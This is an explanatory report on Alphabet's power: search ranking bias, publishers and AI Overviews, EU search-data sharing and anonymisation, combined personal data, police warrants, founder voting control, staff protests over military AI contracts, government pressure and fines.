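No audit, court case or leaked document has shown that Google deliberately changed its rankings or AI answers to help a party or candidate. What comes closest is a set of internal emails from January 2017, which The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018. In them, Google employees responded to President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries by discussing changes to search that would help people find organisations that supported immigrants. Google said it never carried out any of these ideas.

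The emails are evidence that some staff thought of using search politically. They also suggest that a secret campaign would be risky, because employees who disagree can talk to journalists. A crude slant in an AI product is also easy to see. In February 2024 Gemini's image generator, which Google had tuned to show a range of people, produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. Users noticed within weeks of the generator's release, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people.

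There is much better evidence that Google tilts search results for profit. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission imposed two Digital Markets Act fines on Google, totalling €890 million, which Google is appealing. It imposed €460 million of this because Google had given its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominent positions in search than competing services, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*. The rest was for preventing app developers from freely telling users about cheaper offers outside the Play store. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the decision "product degradation driven by a small group of self-serving complainants", according to CBS News' *Google fined $1 billion by EU over its Play app store*.

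The decision proves that ranking can serve the owner's interests, but it is weak evidence that Google tilts results for political ends. Google earns money whenever a traveller books through its own hotel service. It would gain nothing so direct or certain from a particular candidate's victory, and being caught favouring one could drive users away and bring hostile laws.

Commercial bias is also easier to prove than political bias. A hotel website can count the visitors it loses and has good reason to complain, and regulators can compare its ranking with that of Google's own service. There is no agreed standard for a neutral answer to "who should I vote for", so a regulator would have to infer political bias from thousands of varying answers or find internal documents about it. The lack of proof of political bias is therefore somewhat less reassuring than it would be in a commercial case.

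Google has openly used its search page to oppose bills that affected its business. In January 2012 it covered its logo with a black bar and linked to a petition against two American copyright bills. Over seven million people signed the petition, and Congress dropped the bills within days, though Wikipedia and many other sites had protested too. In May 2023 Google put a link on its Brazilian home page to an article criticising a bill to regulate online platforms. It removed the link after the government threatened it with fines, but the lower house still postponed its vote. The bill had other powerful opponents, so Google's influence is uncertain.

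In January 2021, while Australia's parliament was considering a law to make Google pay news publishers, Google hid some Australian news sites from about 1 percent of its users there. The company called this an experiment to measure the value of news to its service, but it also showed publishers and legislators what they might lose.

These cases are stronger evidence of Google's political power than the ranking experiments, because Google actually used its position to influence legislation. However, people could see and judge the home-page links, which they could not do with a hidden change to the rankings. Governments can also press Google to remove apps or videos for their own political purposes.

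### Why publishers stay in AI answers

AI Overviews draw on other people's web pages, and publishers rely on Google for readers. Until 2026 a website could stay out of overviews only by leaving Google Search or removing the descriptions under its links. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, cites a 2019 Google experiment in which showing links without descriptions cut news publishers' traffic by 45 percent. Websites could separately opt out of having their pages used to train Gemini, but this did not keep them out of overviews.

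Economists call this a tie, in which a supplier provides something essential only to partners who also accept a second deal. Here the essential thing is a place in search, and the second deal is supplying text for Google's AI answers.

This is one of the clearer effects of combining Alphabet's businesses. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic cannot offer websites nearly as much search traffic in exchange for their text, so they may have to pay for what Google gets free. If separate companies owned Google Search and its AI answers, the AI company would also have to bargain with publishers or buy access from the search company.

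The lost visits can cost publishers advertising revenue. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that at least half of the pages that overviews cite carry advertising. Publishers earn nothing from those ads when people don't visit the pages, while Google still shows its own ads on the same results pages as the overviews. The music site Stereogum blamed overviews for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue. If news organisations lose income on that scale, they can pay for less reporting, which leaves less news for voters to find through any search engine.

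On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features without losing their place in ordinary results. Google said it would offer the choice worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). The order also lets publishers stop Google from using their content for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Google must clearly name and link to its sources, make all the changes within nine months, and publish a compliance report every six months (陳, 2026, *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*).

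Google opened the setting to all websites on 31 August. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, looked for websites that kept their place in ordinary results but disappeared from overviews. She focused on about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI companies from collecting their pages, since these had the most reason to leave. After a week, overviews still cited more than 99.5 percent of the ones for which she had full records. By mid-November there was still no sign that websites were leaving. Only Zyppy, a search consultancy, had publicly said it used the setting, and it left for four weeks as a test.

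A website that leaves AI answers gives up its links in overviews, but Google can usually write the same answer from a competitor's page, so the website still loses ordinary clicks to the overview and gets nothing in return. Leaving would hurt Google only if a large share of the good sources on a subject left together, but each would do better to stay while the others left. Liu concludes that the old penalty was not what kept most websites in AI answers. She thinks rules on payment, attribution and collective bargaining would help publishers more than an individual right to leave, although eleven weeks is too short to tell whether that right will eventually strengthen their position.

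Since December 2025, the European Commission has been investigating whether Google used publishers' content in AI overviews without letting them refuse. It sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out setting, with answers due by 28 August, three days before most publishers could use the setting (Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). In the United States, the education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media sued Google over the same practice. A district court dismissed both suits in 2026, and the companies have appealed.

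## What does data combined from many products add?

Google can use the data it collects in two ways. It can pool queries, clicks and video views from millions of users to improve its products and to learn what a population wants or fears. It can also keep one person's mail, photos, locations and search history together under a single account, which could help somebody predict, persuade or watch that person. Most of the value of the pooled data comes from Google Search, so an independent search company would have most of it too. Combining products is more likely to matter for personal data, because records from several products can reveal things that no single product's records would.

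### What a search engine learns from clicks

In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Ted, a privacy consultant whom the European Commission paid to help with its rules on search data, describes one of his own searches. He typed "grand prix", clicked on nothing, and changed the query to "grand prix attack", a chess opening. He left the first page he opened after 1.5 seconds and the second after 37.8 seconds. Then he opened a video and did not return to the results. Google could learn from this that some people who type "grand prix" want chess, and that a video may answer them better than the page it had ranked first. One search is weak evidence, but if thousands of people do the same, Google can change the order of its results.

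Google sees far more of these visits than anyone else. According to court findings reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of queries and clicks, an amount that would take Bing over 17 years to collect. Google therefore gathers about 16 times as much of this data each month as Bing does.

That advantage hardly matters for common searches. Suppose two pages compete for first place and 60 percent of people prefer one of them. After n clicks, a search engine's estimate of that 60 percent has a margin of error of about 2√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n). The table uses the 5 trillion searches a year that Google reported in 2025, and assumes one click per search and a rival with a sixteenth of Google's data.

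| How often people make this search | Clicks a year at Google | Margin of error | Clicks a year at the rival | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million searches | 5,000,000 | 0.04 points | 312,500 | 0.2 points |
| Once in 10 billion searches | 500 | 4 points | 31 | 18 points |

Both companies know which page people prefer for the common search. For the rare search, Google's estimate ranges from 56 to 64 percent, while the rival's ranges from 42 to 78 percent, so the rival can't tell which page to put first.

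Rare searches together make up a large part of what people ask. Ted writes that about 15 percent of the queries Google receives each day are new to it, and that users may abandon a search engine that fails on one query in ten. In his 2024 ruling, Judge Mehta cited a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, of which 93 percent had appeared only on Google and less than 5 percent only on Bing. Language models can guess the meaning of a phrase nobody has typed before, which makes click data somewhat less valuable, but Mehta found that the models had not yet replaced it.

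In its decision on search data, the Commission said that Alphabet's chatbots are better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant at finding material on the web because of what Google has learned from Search, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*. If so, Alphabet gains a limited advantage from combining Search data with its chatbots. Another AI developer can pay a search company for results, but it can't normally buy the record of what people did with them.

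Search logs can also show what worries a population, sometimes before officials know. In 2008 Google began estimating flu outbreaks from searches about symptoms. The estimates were good at first, but in the winter of 2012–13 they were about twice as high as the official American figures for doctor visits, and Google later stopped publishing them. Google's pandemic reports, based on phone locations, were more useful to governments. From April 2020 they showed health officials in 131 countries how much people were staying at home. Google decided what to measure and publish, and few governments could have produced the same figures.

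### What Google must share in Europe

The Digital Markets Act already required Google to share search data with competitors, and in March 2024 it began offering a dataset. Only one company took a licence, and it bought just a small sample. On 16 July 2026 the Commission set out in detail what Google must offer instead, with sharing to start in January 2027. PPC Land's account of the full decision and the European Commission's own summary show how much will change:

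| | Google's offer | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries removed for privacy | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Daily files with a record of each search |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days, otherwise as fresh as Google's own where feasible |
| AI chatbots that search the web | Excluded | Included |
| Price | Up to €9.9 million for a full quarter | Cost of sharing plus a capped return, with few exceptions |
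| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |

Google must hand over what people typed, which results they saw and where on the page, what they clicked and roughly how long they stayed. It does not have to share its ranking software. To receive the data, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of operating a search service there or, if it is newer, more than €50 million in investment. The company may use the data to improve its search engine, or the part of a chatbot that looks things up, but not to train a general-purpose AI model.

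The order covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, though Google has to share only the first query of each AI Mode session. The Commission considers Gemini another way into Google Search but left Gemini's data for later talks. As people move their questions from the search box to the Gemini app, more of the useful data could fall outside the order.

Better data may not win rivals many users, since worse results did little to deter people from using Bing in the experiment on search defaults. Chatbots may benefit more than small search engines because many chatbots already have large audiences. PPC Land notes that Bing and DuckDuckGo are better prepared to use the data than European challengers such as Ecosia and Qwant.

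Mehta's American order also requires Google to give "qualified competitors" data on how people use search results, along with parts of its index of the web, at marginal cost (Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*). The order doesn't cover advertising data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute worries that Mehta cut back the government's proposals so far that they may no longer work.

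### How to remove the searcher from a search

The danger of sharing search data became clear in 2006, when the internet company AOL released millions of queries with a number in place of each user's name. One user had searched for numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a particular housing development. Each query would have revealed little by itself, but because they all carried the same number, reporters found the woman who had typed them.

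The Commission's method therefore starts by separating each person's searches. Google must delete account details, internet addresses and exact times, leaving only the day. It then breaks each query into words, names, addresses and similar pieces, and drops the whole record unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each piece. Google also removes the longest 5 percent of queries in each language, since these may contain text pasted by accident.

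Next, Google replaces the searcher's location with a region, typically of 150,000 to 800,000 people. If fewer than 1,000 signed-in users shared that region, language and type of device that day, Google gives only the country. If the country-level group is also too small, Google drops the record. Finally, it may link up to three searches when a person was clearly refining the same question.

Suppose someone in Ghent searches in Dutch for cheap flights to Lisbon with a wheelchair. Google's old method would probably have dropped the query, because it required 30 signed-in users to have typed exactly the same words. The new method would keep it, since every word in it is common. If the searcher had added a booking number, either method would drop the query.

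Google objects that Europeans' private searches would reach "unfamiliar companies" without proper anonymisation or users' consent (Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*). It told journalists in April that its security team took less than two hours to link queries to named people. The Commission replied that the tests involved 10 to 15 engineers and ran for at least two months. It also said Google had selected the worst cases and ignored the contracts and audits that will bind recipients of the data.

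Like Google, the independent researcher Lukasz Olejnik and Josep Pujol of Brave, which runs a competing search engine, thought the April draft was too weak, according to TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*. The Commission then raised the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000 and removed the web addresses of advertisements. Its experts tested how easily someone could work out which searches came from the same person. In a group of 1,000 queries, they could link searches on related topics as little as 10 percent of the time, and they did little better than chance with unrelated searches. Very similar searches were much easier to link, but they add less to a profile.

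Some risk remains, mainly that a recipient's employee might break the rules. Recipients must keep the data apart from their other records, delete it after 13 months and pass an independent audit every year. Neither side's evidence is independent. Ted worked for the Commission, and Google paid several of the people who responded to the public consultation.

On 29 September Google asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order, citing a risk of serious harm to users' privacy (The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026)). If the court agrees, sharing will not begin in January.

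### One person's day

The Commission's order separates records that Google can keep together for its own use. Dana, a hypothetical warehouse worker in Ohio, has an Android phone and has left her Google history settings on.

| Time | What Dana does | Product | What the record shows by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | Searches for whether an employer can fire people for discussing pay | Search | She has a legal question, perhaps from the news |
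| 12:20 | Gets a message from a colleague: "Thursday at 7, same place" | Gmail | They are meeting, for some reason |
| 19:00 | Spends two hours in a church hall | Android | She was in the hall |
| 21:30 | Watches two videos on how workers form a union | YouTube | The subject interests her |
| 22:10 | Asks for help with a short speech to nervous listeners | Gemini | She has to speak in public |

Together, the records show that Dana is helping to organise a union. They also show who is working with her, where the group meets and what she is afraid of. Her employer would want to know this, and she may not have told her family. If her colleagues use Google too, their accounts could identify most of the group.

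If five separate companies each had one piece of the record, none of them could easily tell that its piece mattered. Even so, a single good source can reveal a lot about a person. In 2015 the psychologists Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell found that a computer with 150 of someone's Facebook likes could judge their personality better than a family member could. The joined record mostly adds detail about plans, places and companions, which is more useful for watching Dana than for guessing her personality.

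It is less clear how much this detail would help someone persuade her. In the British experiments on AI persuasion, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point on a 100-point scale, though the models had far less information about each person than Dana's account contains.

### Gemini's Personal Intelligence

Google now offers to combine some of these records for the user's benefit. In January 2026 it introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional Gemini feature, to paying subscribers in the United States. Users can connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini. When a user asks a question, Gemini selects the sources that might help, retrieves the relevant items and uses them to write its answer.

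Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, described using it while queuing at a tyre shop. Gemini found the tyre size for his family's van, suggested all-weather tyres because of road trips it had found in Google Photos, and got the van's number plate from a picture. An ordinary chatbot could have told him the tyre size, but it couldn't have based a suggestion on his road trips or found his number plate.

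The feature is off until the user turns it on, and she can choose which apps to connect. Google says it does not train its models directly on people's Gmail inboxes or photo libraries. It does train on some of the questions people ask Gemini and the answers they get, after filtering or obscuring personal details. If an answer to Dana quotes her colleague's message and the filter misses it, part of that message could end up in training data. Outsiders have no easy way to check whether this happens.

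Whether Google trains on her mail matters less for this kind of power than people often assume, because Gemini can look up the message about Thursday whenever it needs to.

Other companies can build something similar with the user's permission. ChatGPT can connect to a Gmail account, and Microsoft's Copilot can read the mail and documents that many employers already keep with Microsoft. A rival would find it harder to get years of someone's searches and YouTube viewing, although European users can ask Google to transfer a copy. PPC Land reports that Gemini has had access to calls and messages on Android that other assistants lacked. The EU's Android decision is meant to close that gap.

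### Legal limits on combining data

European law restricts combining data across products more than American law does. Under the Digital Markets Act, Google needs a person's consent before it combines personal data from a designated service, such as Search, YouTube or Android, with data from its other services. If the person refuses, Google must still offer them a less personalised but equivalent service, and it can't ask again for the same purpose within a year. Since March 2024, Europeans have been able to choose which of several Google services to link.

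The Commission did not designate Gmail, so this rule does not cover combining Gmail with another undesignated service. In 2023, Google separately promised Germany's competition authority that it would offer similar choices for more than 25 other services, including Gmail. The EU's general data protection law also requires a legal basis for each use of personal data.

These rules depend largely on consent. They protect people who want to keep their searches separate from their videos, but not people who agree to combine them to get a better assistant, which Personal Intelligence gives them a good reason to do.

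The United States has no general federal privacy law. In 2012 Google merged most of its privacy policies so that it could combine data from different services, and account holders who objected could do little except stop using those services. American courts mainly punish companies for breaking their privacy promises. In September 2025, for example, a jury ordered Google to pay $425 million for collecting data from people who had turned off a tracking setting.

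### What governments can get

Governments can also use the data without collecting it themselves. In the first half of 2023, they sent Google just over 200,000 requests for information about its users, and Google supplied at least some data in about four out of five cases. Most requests concern particular accounts. With a broad enough warrant for one user's account, an investigator could get that person's mail, searches, viewing history and Gemini chats from a single company.

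Police use geofence warrants to ask Google whose phones were in a particular place. Google received 982 of these warrants in the United States in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. Police used one after a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019 (Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026)). They asked about phones within 150 metres around the time of the robbery, and Google gave them anonymous records for 19 phones. Police narrowed these to nine, got two hours of movements for each, and then asked for three names, one of which was Okello Chatrie's.

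To find those 19 phones, Google had to search the location history of everyone who had the feature switched on. In a different case, a federal appeals court put the number of such accounts at 592 million. No police force had a record like this one, which Google had built for maps and advertising.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The court had ruled similarly in 2018 on days or months of location records from phone companies, and has now applied the principle to a few hours of data from Google (UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*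 (2026)).

Police therefore need a valid warrant, but they had a warrant in this case. The court left lower courts to decide whether a warrant that covers everyone near a building is specific enough, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains.

By then Google could no longer answer such a warrant. In December 2023 it had announced that it would store location history on people's phones, delete it after three months by default, and encrypt any backup so that Google could not read it. Dana's visit to the church hall would now stay on her phone, unless she had looked up directions or put the meeting in her calendar. Google's engineers took away a police power that the courts had only begun to restrict, though police can still get location records from phone companies or seize the phone itself.

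Police can request the search history that Google stores. After an arson attack killed five people in Denver in 2020, they asked Google who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. The answer led them to three teenagers, and in 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the search data as evidence. Google could prevent such requests by storing less, but it uses search history to rank results and to personalise Gemini's answers.

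## Who can direct Alphabet, and who can stop it?

In 2023 Google chose to keep location history on people's phones, but later managers could move it back to Google's servers. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have the final say over who those managers are because they still hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Outside shareholders and staff have rarely changed the company's course since 2018. Governments have had more success in getting Google to pay publishers, remove apps and rewrite contracts, although some relied on threats and one court case took eleven years.

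### Two founders with ten votes a share

Alphabet has three classes of shares:

| Class | Shares, April 2026 | Votes per share | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, traded | 5.82 billion | 1 | 41.1% |
| B, held almost entirely by insiders | 0.84 billion | 10 | 58.9% |
| C, traded and used to pay staff | 5.46 billion | 0 | 0% |

On 6 April, Page had 27.4 percent of the votes and Brin had 25.3 percent, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Their combined 52.7 percent came from voting shares that made up only about 6 percent of all Alphabet's shares. The largest outside holder listed, the fund manager BlackRock, had 2.5 percent of the votes. Alphabet has sold new shares since then, so the founders' percentages may now be slightly lower.

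The founders have a majority only when they vote together, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide. They would also lose their majority if they sold about 71 million Class B shares, less than a tenth of what they hold. A Class B share has to become a Class A share before it can trade on the market, so for each share sold, the founders lose ten votes and the buyer gains one. After selling x million shares, they would have (7,480 − 10x) million of (14,181 − 9x) million votes, which is half when x is about 71.

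Alphabet counts seven of its ten directors as independent. The other three are Page, Brin and Pichai. Shareholders can remove a director without giving a reason, so the two founders together could remove a director who opposed them both.

At the annual meeting in June 2026, shareholders voted on ten proposals from other shareholders. The board opposed all ten, and all ten failed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company, estimates how the votes would have gone without Class B:

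| Proposal | Support | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on governance of data privacy | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |

The estimate assumes that every Class B share voted with the board, but Alphabet does not disclose how those shares voted. If the estimate is roughly right, the founders' own votes keep them in control. The first proposal asked the board to phase out the extra votes. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reproduces a version that would do so over seven years. But outside shareholders would also have rejected every proposal about AI, so equal votes might not make Alphabet more cautious.

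Some shareholders got more from a lawsuit that pension funds brought over Alphabet's antitrust troubles. In a 2025 settlement, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Alphabet set up the committee that October, and the committee met once before the end of the year.

### What staff could stop in 2018

Google's staff once had more influence than its shareholders. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse video from surveillance drones, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates accepted international norms. Protests also helped to end Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China.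 But the Pentagon continued Maven, because other companies took over Google's work.

In February 2025 Google removed its promise about weapons and surveillance. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", Fortune (2026) reported. More than 600 staff, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had already signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, according to L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

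Google did not tell its staff that it had signed a deal with the Pentagon. They found out from news stories shared in group chats, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. One DeepMind researcher, who later quit, said in Transformer that he had written a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to oversee military use. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, then the head of DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they never replied.

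The contract says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt this wording binds the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the contract also bars Google from vetoing the government's lawful operational decisions.

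A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that protest had become harder because layoffs have made staff more worried about their jobs, and because Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

The money can hardly explain Google's decision. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that such deals were worth up to $200 million each. Alphabet takes in that much every three and a half hours. Refusing could have cost far more. When Anthropic rejected the "any lawful purpose" wording, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google has many more contracts that the administration could threaten if it turned hostile, and the two were also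 fighting over Google's search monopoly.

Some staff are now trying to get legal rights instead of relying on petitions. On 12 November 2026 two unions asked a British government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to order a union ballot at DeepMind, for which about 1,000 people would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. Stan explains in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) that another union, Prospect, can recruit inside Google's British offices because a new law gives unions a right of access.

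The organisers at DeepMind want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that automates killing. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number of staff at 1,200 and reports that the organisers expected a vote soon. But when a union wins recognition this way, British law requires the employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, so staff would gain a right to refuse military work only if Google agreed to it.

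Staff can also leave. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, in which she urged colleagues to "stay human". The BBC found several others who had recently resigned or were thinking about it, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). So far these departures have not changed the Pentagon contract.

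### Threatening to leave a country

Google has threatened several times to withdraw a service when a government tried to make it pay for news. In January 2021 the head of Google Australia told a Senate committee that a proposed law would leave the company with "no real choice but to stop making Google Search available". The threat was believable because Google had closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010 rather than keep censoring it. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied that Australia did not respond to threats, and Microsoft offered to expand Bing there.

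Both sides then gave way. Google kept Search open and signed deals with large publishers, including News Corp. Parliament passed the law in February but changed it so that the government had to consider such deals before forcing a company to bargain. In the years that followed, the government did not use that power against Google, so Google paid publishers without an arbitrator setting the price.

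Google regularly hid news from some users during these disputes, as it had in Australia that January. In early 2023 it blocked news for just under 4 percent of Canadian users for about five weeks while parliament considered a similar law. After the law passed, Google said it would remove all links to Canadian news. In November it agreed to keep the links and pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year, below the government's earlier estimate of 172 million. Meta, which owns Facebook, blocked news in Canada instead.

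In April 2024 Google began hiding links to California news sites from a small share of users in the state, because of a bill that would have made it pay publishers. In August legislators shelved the bill in return for a journalism fund that Google and the state would both pay into.

From November 2024, Google hid European publishers' news from 1 percent of users in eight EU countries. A Paris court had stopped it from including France. Google reported that usage fell by about 0.8 percent and that its advertising revenue did not measurably change. The result supports Google's claim that it earns little from news, but it also shows that Google could carry out a threat to remove news and lose little revenue. A publisher that lost its Google traffic for a month would suffer much more than Google would.

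If Google withdrew all of Search from a country, it would give up its advertising revenue there, and its users would try other search engines. The experiment on search defaults suggests that some would not come back. This is probably why Google has offered to remove news far more often than it has threatened to withdraw Search.

### Removing apps for governments

Russia put more direct pressure on Google. Before the parliamentary election of September 2021, supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny made an app that showed voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party in their district. Google and Apple removed it from their stores on the first day of voting. The Washington Post later reported that Russian agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her to have the app taken down within 24 hours or go to prison. Google moved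 her to a hotel, but the agents went there too.

The removal took information away from voters when they needed it most. It also shows that a large market value gives a company little protection from a government that can arrest its staff. Google resisted more after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when the company had less left in Russia to protect. It stopped selling advertising there and blocked Russian state broadcasters on YouTube, and its Russian subsidiary went bankrupt after the authorities seized its bank account.

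In October 2025 Google removed apps that let people report sightings of US immigration agents, including one called Red Dot. Apple had just taken down a similar app, ICEBlock, after the attorney general, Pam Bondi, demanded it. Google said it had received no such demand, and that the apps broke its rules because they shared the location of a vulnerable group that had recently faced violence. Supporters saw the apps as a way to warn neighbours about raids.

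If Google's account is accurate, the government got what it wanted without asking. This kind of influence is hard to measure because outsiders can't easily tell whether managers acted because they expected a demand or purely out of concern for safety.

### YouTube's settlement with Trump

YouTube suspended Donald Trump's account after his supporters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, and Trump sued. His case looked weak because the First Amendment restricts censorship by the government, not by private companies, and a judge had dismissed his similar suit against Twitter in 2022. But on 29 September 2025, when Trump was president again, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle, including $22 million for a new White House ballroom, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta and X, formerly Twitter, had settled their cases with Trump earlier that year.

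The payment is hard to explain by legal risk alone. Companies often settle weak lawsuits because trials are slow and expensive, but this plaintiff also led the government that was asking two courts to break up or restrict parts of Google. There is no evidence that he offered anything in return, and the government did not drop its cases.

A week earlier, Alphabet's lawyers had told a congressional committee that the Biden administration had pressed the company to remove pandemic videos that broke none of YouTube's rules. They called such pressure "unacceptable and wrong". YouTube also said that people it had banned under old rules on election and pandemic misinformation could apply to return. Both administrations therefore tried to influence what YouTube carried, and Alphabet criticised the Biden administration only after it had left office.

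### Verifying every Android developer

Until recently, people could still install an app that Google had removed from the Play store by getting it elsewhere, such as from the developer's website. Google announced in August 2025 that it would start blocking apps from unverified developers even when they came from outside the store. It scheduled the rule to begin in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and to reach other countries from 2027. The rule applies to Android phones certified to carry Google's apps, including nearly all of those sold outside China.

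To be verified, a developer must give Google a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and may have to upload an identity document. Google says the rule will stop criminals it has caught from returning under a new name. It found over 50 times more malware in apps from the internet than in apps from Play. After developers protested, Google promised experienced users a slower way to install unverified apps. Anyone with a computer and some technical knowledge can also install them over a cable.

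Google has not said that it will use verification to judge what an app is for. But the system lets it block a developer's apps on almost every Android phone in a country, which it could not do when it removed Navalny's app. Google would also have the developers' names, which a government could demand. A programmer in an authoritarian country might therefore decide not to make a voting app. A separate company that owned only Android would have the same power, so this power does not come from Alphabet's combination of businesses.

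European courts have set some limits on using security as a reason to exclude apps. In 2021 Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million for keeping an electric car charging app off Android Auto, the system that shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google had raised security concerns. According to Digital Watch's *Google loses European court battle over Android Auto access*, the EU's highest court sided with the authority in 2025 and said that a dominant company must let other apps connect unless they pose a genuine security risk.

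### Eleven years over Android

The case about Google's contracts with phone makers shows how long legal control can take. Digital Policy Alert gives the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| April 2016 | It sends Google its formal objections |
| July 2018 | It finds that Google broke the law and fines it €4.343 billion |
| October 2018 | Google appeals |
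| September 2022 | The General Court confirms most of the decision and lowers the fine |
| June 2025 | An adviser to the Court of Justice gives her opinion |
| 2 July 2026 | The Court of Justice dismisses Google's appeal |

The Commission objected to three kinds of contract. As in the United States, phone makers had to install Google Search and Chrome if they wanted the Play store. They also had to promise not to sell phones with versions of Android that Google had not approved. The third kind gave phone makers and network operators a share of Google's advertising revenue only if they kept rival search engines off certain phones. The General Court rejected the Commission's findings about these payments and set the fine at €4.125 billion.

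Google argued that people used its apps because they were better. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), the judges accepted that people tend to stay with preinstalled apps, and said Google had not shown that preference or quality alone explained this behaviour. The Commission did not always have to work out what would have happened without Google's contracts, and it did not have to prove that the contracts could shut out a rival as efficient as Google. That test is hard to apply when Google's size is part of the reason rivals are less efficient.

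According to PPC Land, this reasoning will matter more than the fine because the Commission can use it against other dominant companies. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) welcomed the ruling. Companies that lost business because of the contracts can now rely on the finding when they sue Google in national courts. In November 2025, after a similar case about shopping results, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €572 million to two price-comparison companies.

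Google had to change its contracts in 2018 even though it appealed, because an appeal does not normally suspend the Commission's orders. But the contracts had already held rivals back while smartphones spread across Europe and people got used to Google on them. The later choice screens led few of those people to switch to rivals.

### What a fine costs Alphabet

Google's two Digital Markets Act fines of July 2026 totaled €890 million, or about $1.02 billion. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that this was the largest total penalty for any company under the Act. Alphabet's third-quarter revenue was about $127.6 billion, or $58 million an hour, so it takes in enough to cover both fines in about 18 hours.

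Comparing a fine with revenue makes it look smaller than it is, since companies pay fines out of what is left after costs. The table gives both comparisons at the rates for that quarter:

| Payment | Amount | Time to take in as revenue | Time to earn as operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's settlement with Trump | $24.5 million | 25 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| Digital Markets Act fines, July 2026 | $1.02 billion | 18 hours | 2.3 days |
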